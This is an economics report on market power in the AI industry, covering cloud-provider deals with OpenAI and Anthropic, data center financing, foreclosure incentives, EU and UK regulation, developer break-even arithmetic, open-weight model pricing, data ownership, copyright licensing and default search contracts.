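OpenAI's original contract forbade it to seek cloud services from anyone but Microsoft, according to *The real winners of the AI Race*, by the Dutch research group SOMO. A later version loosened this by giving Microsoft a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could use another provider only if Microsoft declined the work.

Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power in an agreement the two companies announced in October 2025. OpenAI promised to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after its restructuring. Microsoft also kept its share of OpenAI's revenue and, for now, the exclusive right to sell software developers access to OpenAI's models through its cloud.

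In April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that this exclusivity would end too. OpenAI may now sell its products on any cloud, though new ones normally appear on Azure first. Microsoft keeps its license to OpenAI's technology until 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap, while Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own sales.

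According to press reports, OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, which would be $2 billion on its third-quarter revenue of $10 billion. The companies gave no timetable for the $250 billion of Azure purchases, but these would average almost $9 billion a quarter if spread evenly to the end of 2032. Together the two payments would be about $11 billion, or 110% of OpenAI's revenue in that quarter. The actual proportion was probably lower, because such purchases usually start small and grow. OpenAI can promise so much only because it expects far higher revenue later and its shareholders cover the difference until then. Microsoft has to spend part of the Azure payments on chips and electricity, whereas the revenue share costs it almost nothing to collect.

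Anthropic's spending commitment to Amazon is a smaller share of its revenue. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024. In April 2026 it added $5 billion and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. That averages $2.5 billion a quarter, about 15% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. If Amazon invests the full $25 billion, it will receive about four dollars in cloud orders for each new dollar invested.

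In the same month, Google agreed to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, of which $30 billion depends on Anthropic's performance. Court documents from early 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of the company but had no voting rights or board seat. Google's influence over Anthropic therefore comes more from supplying TPUs than from owning shares.

Anthropic is not tied to either investor. It sells its models on all three of the largest clouds, and in November 2025 it agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, which promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. OpenAI buys from Oracle, Amazon and CoreWeave as well as Microsoft. In 2025 Gambacorta and Shreeti described cloud companies as locking developers in through exclusive contracts. By late 2026 the largest developers were no longer locked in this way, though they had achieved this by making very large commitments to several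 cloud companies at once.

### How cloud companies pay for data centers

To meet these orders, cloud companies are building at a rate that few others could finance. The five largest US technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to the OECD, which cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. Later plans exceed that forecast. According to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026), Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, which adds up to as much as $740 billion.

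For years these companies paid for their data centers mainly out of profits from advertising, software and retail. In 2026 some could no longer cover the cost this way. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026) reports that Alphabet and Meta were spending more cash than their businesses brought in. Reuters's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year. That equals about 40% of the four companies' planned spending, although the bond figure may not cover exactly the same companies and some of the bonds replace old debt.

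If demand disappoints, a company that builds with retained profits can stop building, and its shareholders bear the loss. Borrowing adds interest that the company must keep paying whether or not anyone rents its servers. The $3 trillion in future commitments also includes leases of up to 30 years, while accelerators may be out of date after a few years. Lenders now share the risk that AI revenue will arrive too late to cover these costs.

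Large companies can also borrow at lower interest rates. Suppose a large company and a smaller one each borrow $10 billion for accelerators and repay it in equal annual installments over five years. The large company, borrowing at 5%, would pay about $2.3 billion a year, while the smaller one, borrowing at 10%, would pay about $2.6 billion, or 14% more for the same machines.

Several newer suppliers are growing quickly. Revenue from renting out accelerators was rising by more than 200% a year in late 2025, according to TechInsights' *Cloud Market Growth Rate Rises Again in Q3; Biggest Ever Sequential Increase*. Oracle's cloud revenue reached $11.6 billion in the quarter it reported in September 2026. CoreWeave has 2% of a market that doubled in two years.

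Oracle and CoreWeave both depend heavily on a few customers. Oracle has a contract with OpenAI that press reports put at $300 billion, so its ability to repay its debts depends partly on a customer whose losses exceed its revenue. CoreWeave received 62% of its 2024 revenue from Microsoft. It was then more a source of extra capacity for Microsoft than a competitor to the largest cloud companies, and Microsoft could take the work back once its own data centers were ready. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, told Haranas that many newcomers would struggle to make a profit and that he expected consolidation. If lenders become cautious, Amazon, Microsoft or Google might buy data centers from failed competitors at a discount.

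### Whether a cloud company would cut off a rival developer

Cutting off a rival AI developer (foreclosure) is more likely to be profitable for a cloud company when servers are scarce, because the company can rent the developer's servers to someone else. Suppose a cloud company makes $2 billion a year from renting servers to a developer. If it cut the developer off, some of the developer's customers would switch to the cloud company's own models and bring in $1 billion a year. If no one else wanted to rent the servers, the cloud company would lose $2 billion a year to gain $1 billion.

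In a shortage, another tenant would take the servers, so the cloud company would gain the $1 billion at almost no cost. *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean, 2026) reports that the three largest cloud companies were all short of capacity in the third quarter, so foreclosure is cheaper now than it would be in a normal market.

Owning part of the developer makes foreclosure less attractive. If the cloud company holds 15% of the shares and the cutoff would reduce the developer's profit by $8 billion a year, its part of the loss is $1.2 billion, which is more than it would gain. But the same shares give it a reason to favor this developer over others. A cloud company with a stake in Anthropic profits when a start-up that competes with Anthropic has to wait for servers. Partnerships may therefore protect the developers that have them at the expense of others.

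Buying from several clouds protects OpenAI and Anthropic well. If Google withheld capacity, Anthropic could move some work to Amazon or Microsoft, and Google would have damaged its own investment. This protection is weaker in a shortage, when the other clouds have little capacity to spare. Small developers are less protected because they can seldom afford to adapt their software to several kinds of chip and have no long-term contracts to fall back on.

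Integration can also lower prices by removing a markup, as in the example of two monopolies. Google comes closest to the single owner in that example. It designs chips, runs a cloud and develops models, so it can offer Gemini without paying Nvidia's margin or another cloud company's.

Low prices can exclude rivals too. Suppose an integrated company spends $4 on the computing for each sale of a service but charges other developers $8 for the same computing. The company and the developers each have $2 of other costs per sale. If the company sells the service for $9, it makes $3, while an equally efficient developer would spend $10 and lose $1. Customers benefit while the price stays at $9, but they may lose later if the other developers give up and the company raises its price. A competition authority would need to know the company's internal costs to distinguish this from ordinary efficiency,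 and those costs are seldom public.

The evidence for foreclosure so far consists more of contracts and incentives than of proven refusals to supply. OpenAI and Anthropic have gained freedom to choose their suppliers, which makes it hard to argue that the cloud companies control them. Foreclosure is a more serious danger for developers too small to attract investment from a cloud company or to sign a contract worth billions of dollars.

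### European and British measures

On December 8, 2026, the European Commission made AWS and Azure the first cloud services subject to the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU law that sets special duties for very large platforms, or "gatekeepers". Neither service met the automatic test of 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business customers a year in the EU. Kirkwood (2026) explains in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* that cloud companies sell mostly to businesses under contract, so their individual users are hard to count. The Commission instead used its power to designate gatekeepers after an investigation, having opened one into AWS and Azure in November 2025.

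The European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* gives reasons similar to the account of lock-in above. AWS and Azure are the two largest clouds in the EU and have led the market for nearly two decades, and their proprietary features make it hard for businesses to switch. The Commission adds that heavy investment in AI services reinforces these features.

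Amazon and Microsoft have six months, until June 2027, to comply. Kirkwood singles out two duties. Under Article 6(6), they may not restrict customers' ability to switch between software and services that run on their clouds, and under Article 6(9), they must let customers transfer their data continuously and in real time. Article 6(2) also matters to AI developers because it bars a gatekeeper from using its business customers' private data to compete with them. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide annual revenue, or 20% for repeated breaches (Stan, 2026, *The EU is about to declare AWS and Azure gatekeepers*).

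These duties should make it easier for ordinary businesses to leave their cloud provider. They do much less about the supply of compute to AI developers, since they don't require Amazon to give a competing developer the newest chips at the same time as its own developers. Kirkwood observes that few of the law's other articles suit cloud services, and the Commission is still investigating whether the DMA can deal with the sector's problems.

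*EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amazon says it will challenge the decision in court and that Microsoft objects to the Commission leaving out Google. Microsoft has a point, because Google's cloud revenue doubled in a year while Azure's grew by about 50%. But the DMA applies to companies with an established and lasting position, and Google has been a distant third for most of the market's history.

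Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished its cloud investigation in July 2025. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30% to 40% of British spending on cloud infrastructure, that fees and technical barriers discouraged switching, and that Microsoft's software licenses put Amazon and Google at a disadvantage. It recommended further inquiries into whether Amazon and Microsoft have "strategic market status", which would allow the CMA to set rules for each company.

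The CMA then took a narrower course. In March 2026 it announced that both companies had offered to change their data fees and how well their services work with other clouds. It also said it would open an inquiry in May into Microsoft's business software, including Windows, Office and the AI assistant Copilot. Such inquiries normally take nine months. If the CMA gives Microsoft strategic market status, it could require Microsoft to license its software on equal terms to customers of other clouds, which would remove one reason businesses choose Azure.

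## Competition among developers of AI models

Developers that have secured compute still have to compete for customers. Dozens of companies now offer general-purpose models, and the price of a given quality of answer has fallen steeply since 2023. This rivalry may benefit customers for many years, or it may be a temporary stage in which developers accept losses because they hope to dominate the market later.

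### How many developers can break even

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, give a reason to expect that few developers will survive: training a model is expensive, and the cost stays the same however many people use it. A developer with ten million customers therefore spends a tenth as much on training per customer as an equally good developer with one million. The same model can also correct computer code, edit documents and plan holidays, so its developer can spread the cost over many industries.

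To break even, a developer needs enough gross profit (revenue minus the cost of running the model) to cover the fixed cost of keeping its models among the best. If all developers have equal shares of the market, the number that can do this is

N = m × R / F

Here R is the market's yearly revenue, m is the gross margin, and F is each developer's yearly fixed cost. In the invented market below, the gross margin is 50% and the fixed cost triples in a year.

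| | Revenue, $bn | Gross profit, $bn | Fixed cost per developer, $bn | Developers that break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| Year 2, if revenue doubles | 200 | 100 | 30 | 3 |
| Year 2, if revenue quadruples | 400 | 200 | 30 | 6 |

The market grows in both versions of the second year, but it supports fewer developers if revenue grows more slowly than the fixed cost. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for leading models had grown by a factor of about 3.1 a year. They thought this growth was increasingly pushing the market toward natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve a market more cheaply than several. They also expected revenue to rise quickly, and could not tell whether it would rise faster than compute spending.

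So far revenue has kept up with spending on compute. According to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*, the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic was $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August 2026. The 2026 increase is equivalent to growth of 7.5 times a year. Anthropic's compute spending is growing four times a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If both rates continued, the number of developers that could break even would nearly double each year, but Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter.

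A rough calculation for 2026 suggests that gross profit could fund three or four developers spending as much as Anthropic on compute for research and training. At a gross margin of 40%, which Epoch AI reports for Anthropic in 2025, revenue of $105 billion would yield $42 billion of gross profit. Anthropic spent perhaps $6 billion on this compute in the first half of 2026, or $12 billion a year, and $42 billion would cover that 3.5 times. The calculation omits the revenue of Google and every other developer, which would raise the number, and salaries, which would lower it. A gross margin of 60% would raise the number to about five.

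The fixed cost of developing an AI model is much larger than the price of one training run. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* examines two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published their accounts when they listed their shares. Most of their research compute went to work other than the final training run, such as experiments. A developer that copies the leaders should need fewer experiments, which would make it cheaper to stay slightly behind them. MiniMax's accounts are consistent with this, but Z.ai's are not.

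The gross margin also depends on how many developers there are. If competition among the five developers in year 1 cut the margin from 50% to 40%, the market's gross profit would be $40 billion and only four could break even. In the extreme case, known as Bertrand competition, sellers of identical products undercut one another until the price equals the cost of producing one more unit. Even two developers would then earn no gross profit, so only a monopolist could recover its training costs.

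Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to this extreme in late 2024, when many observers believed that prices barely covered running costs. A year later, Anthropic's prices were well above its running costs, leaving it a 40% margin. But its gross profit of $1.8 billion paid for less than half of the $4.1 billion it spent on training, so it still depended on investors.

A developer that isn't recovering its training costs keeps selling its model, because that money is already spent and each sale still brings in more than it costs. It gives up when it can't pay for the next model. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the developer Inflection AI and paid the company $650 million for a license. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.AI. Korinek and Vipra suggest that the rising cost of competitive models played an important part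 in all three deals.

### New developers and falling prices

Many developers have entered the market despite these costs. When Korinek and Vipra first drafted their paper in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had no close rival. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on a public leaderboard, where users choose the better of two anonymous answers. The top model had only a 58% chance of beating the fourth-ranked model. Elon Musk's xAI reached third place 17 months after its founding, which suggests that the market was contestable for anyone who could afford the compute.

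The OECD found that the number of language model developers rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and the number of active models from 22 to 453. Over the same period, its index of quality-adjusted prices, which measures what customers pay for models of equal performance, fell by nearly 80%, roughly halving every year.

Cheaper tokens, the fragments of text developers charge for, do not always make a task cheaper. The OECD notes that AI agents, which carry out long tasks by calling a model many times, use far more tokens than chatbots. If the price per token falls by 80% but a task takes ten times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much.

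*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on customers' choices. It combines daily prices and usage from the website of OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, with the models' scores on standard tests. It also draws on records of which models business customers used on Microsoft's Azure cloud between July 2023 and June 2025.

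During 2025, the number of developers that had ever offered a model on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85. Nearly all the newcomers released open-weight models, for which it is hardest to charge more than the cost of computing. The number of developers with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer or a licensed partner, stayed at 10 from April onward.

The leading models changed quickly. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of OpenRouter's traffic at some point in 2025. The ten most popular models in December handled about 60% of the traffic, and none of them existed in February.

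Demirer and colleagues also found that the lowest price for a model as capable as GPT-4 fell to about a thousandth of its original level in two years. Their measure fell far more steeply than the OECD's index because it tracks only the cheapest model at one fixed level of ability. The average price customers paid per token hardly changed during 2025 because many switched to newer, better models.

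Developers of closed models rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. Weighted by usage, closed models changed price in 0.9% of weeks and open-weight models in 10.5%. Closed-model developers compete mostly by offering a better product at the old price. Anthropic, for example, launched Claude 4 Sonnet at almost the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A developer that stops improving its models will lose customers even if it keeps its prices low.

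### Why customers still pay more for closed models

By late 2025, at least 14 open-weight models were available from ten or more companies that host them and compete on price and speed to sell access. Demirer and colleagues estimate that open-weight models cost 87% less than closed models with similar test scores.

Competition from open-weight models limits what the developer of a closed model can charge. Suppose a hosting company charges $1 for a task done by an open-weight model, and a customer would pay $6 more for a closed model to do it better. The closed model's developer can charge up to $7. If a new open-weight model, also sold for $1, narrows the quality gap so that the customer would pay only $2 more for the closed model, its developer can charge no more than $3.

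A developer with a leading model can charge a higher price for only a short time. Nagle and Yue (2025) found in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* that open-weight models usually matched the best closed ones on standard tests within three to six months. A developer that spent $2 billion on a model and had six months before a rival matched it would need about $333 million of gross profit a month to recover the money in that time, or about $667 million a month if it had only three months.

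Customers have nevertheless been slow to switch to open-weight models, whose share of OpenRouter traffic rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. In Nagle and Yue's sample, closed models handled 80% of the tokens at about six times the price, and so accounted for more than 95% of the revenue. Many customers chose a closed model even though an open-weight one was cheaper and scored higher on the tests. Nagle and Yue estimate that switching in such cases would have saved customers $24.8 billion market-wide in 2025, though this extrapolates from a very small sample.

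The tests may miss qualities that customers care about, so part of that saving may not be real. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cost $3 per million input tokens when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25. Without its extended-reasoning mode, Claude scored lower than Gemini on a programming test, yet customers on OpenRouter used it more. Nagle and Yue also mention switching costs, brand loyalty and reluctance to use foreign models. Whatever the reason, a developer can charge more than its running costs if its customers do not see other models as equivalent, so Bertrand competition describes this market poorly.

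Open-weight models have become much more popular since these studies. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), Chinese models, many of which are open-weight, handled more than half of OpenRouter's tokens in the week ending November 22, 2026, their 30th week in the lead. Their share of revenue is probably much smaller. If open-weight models handled 53% of the tokens at a sixth of the price of closed models, the same ratio as in 2025, they would account for about 16% of revenue.

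Low revenue could eventually reduce the supply of new open-weight models, because someone has to pay for training them. Meta could give away its Llama models because it earned its money from advertising. A developer without another business has to attract investors or sell related services, and may keep its best model closed.

### Customers missing from the data

Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market for running language models in 2025. Its weekly traffic grew from 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 to 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026). Agents sent 79% of the tokens in November 2026, compared with 19% a year earlier, so the 2025 studies describe a different mix of uses.

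The data also omit ChatGPT subscriptions and contracts that large companies negotiate directly with a developer. A person who pays $20 a month sees no price cut when the price per token falls, although the service may improve. Large companies may pay less than the published prices the OECD uses if they commit to spending a certain amount.

OpenRouter's data probably overstate how readily customers switch models, since its users can do so without signing a new contract or rewriting much code. The Azure records cover more established companies. About half of these companies used more than one model by mid-2025, up from a quarter two years earlier, but most of that half sent over 90% of their work to a single model.

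Treating all uses as one market can hide strong positions in particular uses. Akimitsu's HHI of about 1,150 for 2026 combines all uses, while Demirer and colleagues calculated HHIs of 3,000 to 5,000 for programming, health and marketing on OpenRouter, and nearly 8,000 for translation. A customer who needs a programming model gains little from a wide choice of translation models. However, the leader in programming has changed several times.

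Revenue figures, which include the customers missing from OpenRouter, show that Anthropic overtook OpenAI despite OpenAI's large early lead. Korinek and Vipra report that ChatGPT and Microsoft's products, which ran on OpenAI's models, accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic reported 1.7 times as much revenue as OpenAI, though the two companies' accounting differs somewhat.

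### The shakeout in earlier industries

Many industries had a period of rapid entry before they became concentrated. American car manufacturing attracted new firms for about two decades in the early 1900s, and then most of them left. In *The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries*, Beraja and Buera (2025) built a mathematical model of this pattern to find out when a government should step in.

In one model, firms enter with high production costs, and each has a certain chance per year of a breakthrough that lets it produce cheaply on a large scale. Each firm that succeeds makes success less valuable for the rest. Eventually the firms that are still small leave the market.

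The pattern is sharpest when small firms earn nothing before a breakthrough. A small firm then stays if

λ × V ≥ f

where λ is its chance of a breakthrough per year, V is what the firm would be worth after one, and f is the yearly cost of staying in business. Suppose λ is 5% and f is $1 billion. If the second firm to succeed would be worth $30 billion, trying to become that firm is worth $1.5 billion a year and the small firms stay. If the third would be worth only $15 billion, trying is worth $750 million, so all the small firms leave as soon as two have succeeded. Until then customers see a crowded and lively market.

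Beraja and Buera consider a government that can subsidize small firms, where the subsidy represents any policy that helps new competitors. In their model, concentration is not always harmful, and sometimes the government should do nothing. But if two large firms are too few, a subsidy of just over $250 million a year to each small firm would make it worthwhile for them to try to become the third large firm.

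The government does best to delay its help when a breakthrough makes a firm vastly larger than its rivals. Small firms then enter for the chance to become large and care little about early profits, so the government can promise to help later if the industry becomes too concentrated. When large and small firms differ less in size, early profits influence who enters, and the government has to help throughout.

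Waiting also requires firms to believe the government's promise. In the example, a third large firm would make the second less valuable, so firms might not join the race unless the government promised more than $250 million a year. But once two firms had succeeded, the government could save money by paying only the minimum. If firms foresaw this, the government would have to subsidize them early as well, though most of the help would still come late.

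The government must also be able to stop a large firm from driving out small ones, for example by selling below cost. If antitrust law can't prevent this, the government has to be ready to support small firms as soon as one firm becomes dominant. A believable threat to do so might be enough, because the dominant firm would then gain nothing from trying to drive them out.

To see whether AI meets the condition on size, Beraja and Buera compared large and small firms in 155 digital and AI industries, using data on companies funded by venture capital. In the median industry, a firm at the 90th percentile of size was 40 times as large as one at the 10th. The ratio for carmakers was 33 when the number of firms peaked. Beraja and Buera conclude that governments can wait longer in most of these industries than they could have with cars.

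This only weakly supports waiting in the case of AI developers. The gap between 40 and 33 is small, and the comparison is between employees and cars sold. The data also group together all companies with 251 to 10,000 employees. Most importantly, the sample includes many small businesses that do not train leading models.

The OECD warns that action can come too late, because concentration may become hard to reverse. Korinek and Vipra add that undoing a merger may achieve little after the buyer has absorbed the other company's technology and secrets. Early action has risks too, since a badly designed rule can discourage innovation or give established developers an advantage over newcomers that can't afford to comply.

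Rising training costs make delaying government intervention more dangerous than it is in Beraja and Buera's model, where the cost of staying in business is constant. If $12 billion a year is now enough to compete and that cost tripled twice, a new developer would need $108 billion a year, more than most governments would be willing to subsidize. The problem would be worse if leading developers' models also sped up those developers' research. A government could reasonably wait before subsidizing developers or breaking them up, but it would need to review mergers and prevent the exclusion of competitors in the meantime.

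### Whether low prices will last

Prices for abilities that open-weight models already have will probably stay low. Hosting companies could keep selling those models even if their developers went bankrupt or stopped releasing new ones. Even a dominant closed developer could not charge much for work that a free model does equally well, unless it had some other hold over the customer.

Developers charge more for their best new models than it costs to run them, but to compete they spend the proceeds, and often their investors' money as well, on the next generation. The OECD counted eight developers offering the best performance for the price. The rough calculation for 2026 suggests that only about half that many could break even at the leaders' level of spending. Unless revenue keeps growing faster than training costs, some of them will have to merge, settle for cheaper models or find another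 source of money. Google can pay for training with profits from search advertising, so it could outlast an independent developer with equally good models.

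## Data ownership and control of access to users

An independent developer with a good model and enough compute still needs data and a way to reach customers. Besides having more money, Google records billions of searches a day, and its software runs on most of the world's phones. Companies that collected data or controlled devices before AI arrived can charge for access to them or reserve them for their own models.

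### Three uses of data

In *Is market power in AI inevitable?*, a popular summary of an economics paper, Gans distinguishes the data used to train a model from the input data it receives when someone uses it. Use also produces feedback, which the developer can incorporate into the next version. For example, a developer might train a model on old medical scans with known diagnoses. A hospital then supplies a new patient's scan as input data, and may later provide feedback by reporting whether the model's diagnosis was right. A developer with plenty of old scans may still depend on hospitals for new scans and feedback.

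A chatbot's input data include the web pages it looks up before answering. This practice, called grounding, lets it answer questions about events after its training. Grounding requires an index, a database of web pages like the one behind a search engine. In *United States v. Google LLC*, a ruling in the antitrust case described below, Mehta (2025) cites testimony that an index able to answer 80% of queries is expensive but achievable. The other 20% are rare questions whose answers are on obscure pages that few companies can find.

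Google's records of what people click are less useful to a chatbot than to a search engine. Google considered using them in the initial training of its Gemini models and decided the benefit was not worth the cost. Its search business therefore helps Gemini mainly by supplying good pages for it to look up.

### When feedback helps the leader

A product with more users collects more data, which can improve the product and attract still more users. *Feedback loops and competitive advantage* (Hagiu, 2024) distinguishes learning across users, where one person's data improve the product for everyone, from learning within a single user, where the data improve it only for that person.

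The strength of learning across users depends on how quickly extra data stop helping. Suppose a model's error rate, in percent, is

E = 2 + 10/√n

where n is the number of past cases it has learned from, in millions.

| Cases, millions | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12% |
| 4 | 7% |
| 25 | 4% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 400 | 2.5% |

A newcomer with 1 million cases needs 24 million more to cut its error rate from 12% to 4%. A leader with 100 million needs 300 million more to lower its own by half a percentage point. Even if the leader always has four times as much data, the gap between their error rates shrinks from 5 points when the newcomer has 1 million cases to 1 point at 25 million and half a point at 100 million. With a gap that small, many customers would choose on price.

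However, the newcomer may never get that far. If nobody will use a product that is wrong more than 5% of the time, the newcomer needs about 11 million cases before it has any users to learn from. It must buy those cases or pay people to produce them.

The leader also has an advantage on rare questions. If people ask a question once in every billion searches, a search engine with 9 billion searches receives it nine times, and a rival with 1 billion receives it once. Each additional search for that question would still improve either engine's answers a lot, however much data they have on common questions. Google's lead is roughly this large. Mehta cites an analysis of 3.7 million different phrases that people typed into Google or Microsoft's Bing during one week. Of these, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing.

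What an assistant learns about one user can give its provider an advantage with that user, but not with new customers. An assistant that has spent two years learning one person's habits may suit that person better than an otherwise equally good rival, and the rival cannot catch up by studying other people.

ICLE, a research center that is often skeptical of antitrust intervention, replies that economists have found little evidence that data feedback is a barrier to entry. It adds that a company that uses data to improve its product is simply competing. PYMNTS's *Economists Challenge the ‘Data Equals Power’ Narrative* reports economists' narrower argument that the feedback loop stalls if the company uses its data to show more advertising instead of improving the service. ICLE's objection is strong for chatbots, since Mehta found that Gemini was no more accurate than its competitors despite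 Google's search data. It is weaker for search, where the court heard detailed evidence that rivals lacked the data to answer rare queries.

If diminishing returns are steep, sharing data can help a newcomer a great deal without making the leader's product worse. In the example, a leader that gave a newcomer 24 million cases would still have an error rate of 3%, while the newcomer's would fall to 4%. *Regulating the Feedback Effect* proposes a progressive data-sharing mandate based on this principle, under which companies with larger market shares would have to share more. However, the more data the leader had to share, the less reason it would have to collect it.

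### Who holds the data

*Layered Data Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) sorts the data used in AI by origin: a company's own records, material it licenses, public material such as web pages, and synthetic data, which AI models generate. Radsch argues that these types of data reinforce one another, so an authority that studies one market at a time will underestimate the power of a company that has all four.

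Google comes closest to having them all. It does not own the web pages in its index, but it can often copy pages that others cannot. The US government argued in the search case that websites let Google's crawler copy their pages because Google sends them visitors, but block the crawlers of smaller companies. Google also runs YouTube. People who upload videos keep the copyright but give Google a license, and YouTube's terms forbid anyone else from downloading videos in bulk.

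Meta has the posts and photographs on Facebook and Instagram. X, formerly Twitter, belongs to the same group as the developer xAI, and Korinek and Vipra count this connection among xAI's advantages. Since 2025 X's terms have barred other developers from training models on its posts.

Ordinary companies hold data that web crawlers cannot reach, such as insurance claims, engineering drawings and customer emails. This data is most useful as input to a model. An insurer that combines its claims records with a general-purpose model can switch when a cheaper model appears and keep the records, so it retains most of their value. But many businesses store their documents in Microsoft's or Google's software, where those companies' own assistants can read them with little setup.

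### Copyright payments and the cost of entry

Publishers and authors own much of the best text, and some have begun to collect money for it. In June 2025 a US judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train models on books it had bought and scanned, but not keep a library of pirated copies. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, before legal fees. Authors and publishers usually share the money.

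The settlement does not set a price for training. Buying one copy of each book at $20 would cost $10 million before scanning costs, less than a hundredth of the settlement. Other courts may be less favorable to developers. In the same week, a second judge ruled for Meta in a similar case but warned that training on books without permission would often be illegal if the model's output reduced sales of the originals.

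Large developers have also signed licenses in advance. According to press reports, OpenAI's 2024 agreement with News Corp is worth up to $250 million over five years, and Amazon's 2025 agreement with the New York Times is worth $20 million to $25 million a year. In January 2026 the foundation that runs Wikipedia named Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among the companies that pay it for fast, reliable access to Wikipedia's text, which is free to copy.

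A flat licensing fee is a fixed cost, like training compute. Suppose ten publishers each charge $20 million a year for their articles. The $200 million total is 1% of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion but half of revenue for one that earns $400 million, which may have to go without the articles. If the publishers together charged 1% of revenue instead, or a fee each time a chatbot used an article, a small developer could afford to start licensing articles. Microsoft opened a marketplace in February 2026 in which payment depends on use. Small websites, which seldom have lawyers to negotiate a license, could also earn money from such a system.

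Small developers have cheaper alternatives, including the large collections of web text that nonprofit groups publish and synthetic data generated with an existing model. Synthetic data work best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and help less with facts that the original model can't supply. The strongest developers have the best models for generating synthetic data, and some forbid customers to train competing models on the output.

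Open-weight models have usually matched closed ones on standard tests within months, so exclusive training data can't have been a lasting barrier to the abilities those tests measure. Licensed data probably matter more for current news and specialist subjects, where an answer needs a recent or authoritative source.

### Data that many firms can use at once

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, start from the fact that using data does not deplete them. Any number of companies can train on the same text, whereas only one can run a given accelerator at a time. Society therefore loses something when data are kept exclusive, even if the owner prefers it.

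Suppose 25 hospitals have 1 million scans each, and the learning curve above applies. If each hospital trains a model only on its own scans, each model has an error rate of 12%. If the hospitals share their scans, they can all have a model with an error rate of 4%, and none has fewer scans than before. If a company bought all the scans and kept them to itself, only that company would have the better model.

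Jones and Tonetti use a mathematical model of the economy to compare rules for who owns data. In the model, firms that own data hoard some of it, because selling it to a competitor may help that competitor replace them. They also give too little weight to privacy. People who own their own data sell it to many firms and hold back what they want to keep private. In the numerical examples, letting people own their data came close to the best possible outcome, while a ban on sharing did much worse.

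Ownership also determines who is paid for sharing data. The hospitals' models would be equally accurate whether the fee went to hospitals or to patients. But a patient who bargained alone would get almost nothing, because one scan in 25 million barely changes the error rate. The same is true of one author or one small website, so owning data is worth much more to people who can sell as a group.

### Default settings and bundles

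A default is the product a device uses unless its owner chooses another. Suppose a phone maker has 100 million customers, and Google earns $50 a year in advertising from each person who uses its search engine, while a rival earns $30. If the phone maker presets the rival, 60 million people will switch back to Google. The other 40 million will use whichever search engine is preset, so being the default is worth $2 billion a year to Google and $1.2 billion to the rival. Google can outbid the rival by paying the phone maker slightly more than $1.2 billion a year, and it keeps almost $800 million of the gain.

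The phone maker collects $1.2 billion from search without running a search engine. If the rival earned $45 per user, it could bid up to $1.8 billion, and Google would have to pay more than that to remain the default. Competition for a default can move profit from the market leader to the device maker without changing market shares.

A company with an established product can also reach users by bundling a new product with it. For example, a business might value a specialist's AI assistant at $25 per employee per month and the assistant made by its office-software supplier at $18. If the supplier includes its assistant at no extra charge, the specialist can charge at most the $7 difference. If the specialist's assistant costs $8 to run, the specialist would lose money selling it, even though the business values it more.

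The customer in this example gets a useful assistant free at first, but the price of the bundle may later rise. When Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to personal Office subscriptions in Australia, the annual price of one plan went from A$109 to A$159. Australia's competition regulator sued in October 2025, alleging that Microsoft had hidden the option of a cheaper plan without Copilot. Microsoft apologized and offered refunds.

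### The case against Google Search

The best evidence on defaults comes from the US case against Google. The Justice Department and 11 states sued in October 2020, and a larger group of states followed two months later. They objected to contracts in which Google paid browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers to make its search engine the default. These payments exceeded $26 billion in 2021, about 18% of Google's advertising revenue.

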